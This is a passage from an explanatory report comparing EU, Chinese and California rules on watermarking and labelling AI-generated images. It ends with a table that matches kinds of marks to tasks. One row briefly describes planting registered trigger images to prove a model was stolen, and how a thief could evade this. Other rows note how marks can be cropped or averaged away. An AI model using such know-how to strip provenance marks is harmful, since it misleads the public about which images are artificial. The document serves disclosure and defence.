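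The code is voluntary, but the European Commission (2026) and the EU's AI Board have judged it an adequate way to show compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

The code defines a watermark as imperceptible to people but includes no test of this. Signatories are supposed to measure detection errors and robustness, but the code sets no visibility limit and doesn't call for human viewers. A provider could therefore strengthen its mark to make it more robust, and the code's tests wouldn't reveal that people had begun to see it.

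China relies mainly on visible labels and metadata. Its mandatory standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect in September 2025, and Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* gives an unofficial translation. Visible text at an edge or corner must say that AI generated the image. The text's height must be at least 5% of the image's shortest side, or about 51 pixels on a 1,024 by 1,024 image.

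Article 5 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also requires a hidden label in the file's metadata. The standard allows an invisible watermark in the pixels but doesn't require one. A Chinese official quoted in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* said the mix of labels lets platforms choose solutions that suit their technical capacity. But a screenshot loses the metadata and a crop can remove the visible text, leaving nothing to detect.

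California requires providers to put a hidden mark in images and lets users choose whether to add a visible one. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3* requires a provider to include a "latent disclosure" in every image its system creates. The disclosure must give the provider's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The provider must also offer users the option of a visible label. Both kinds must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible. The rules have applied since August 2026 to generators with more than a million monthly users.

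The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) defines "manifest" as easily perceived, understood or recognised by a person, and "latent" as present but not manifest. Under a literal reading, a faint pattern that people can find with some effort may still count as latent, so California's rule is looser than the European code, which uses the word "imperceptible". According to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), state senators were considering a bill in August 2026 that would drop the visible option.

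| Rules | Machine-readable mark | Invisible watermark | Visible label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act and code | Required of providers | Expected by the code, in addition to signed metadata | Required of those who use AI to make deepfakes |
| China | Required in metadata | Allowed | Required, with a minimum size |
| California | Required | One way to comply | Offered to users as an option |

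A company that serves all three markets could put signed metadata and a hidden watermark in every image, then add visible text where the law requires it or the user requests it. The watermark only needs to carry an identifier, because California law lets the company keep the other details on a linked page.

### Matching the mark to the task

| Task | Who might notice | What they could do | Suitable mark |
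| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find an old or unmarked image again | Nobody | Nothing, since the image hasn't changed | Content hash |
| Trace one leaker | The recipient | Crop the mark out or leak another copy | Hidden fingerprint, repeated across the image |
| Trace several leakers | Recipients who compare copies | Average the copies to weaken the marks | Hidden fingerprint with a collusion-resistant code, read with the help of the original |
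| Trace a recording made in a cinema | The audience, and the person filming | Complain, or blur the mark | Faint watermark spread over many frames |
| Discourage leaks or unpaid use | The recipient or buyer | Remove the visible mark with software | Recipient's name or a logo, with a hidden fingerprint as well |
| Show that a model was trained on a dataset | The thief, by eye or with a program | Delete the marked images before training | Faint marks with correct labels, on as few images as the test allows |
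| Show that a model is stolen | The thief's screening program | Refuse the query or answer falsely | Ordinary-looking trigger images, registered in advance |
| Tell the public that an image is artificial | Everyone, which is the purpose | Crop the label out before sharing | Visible text or icon, with a hidden watermark as well |
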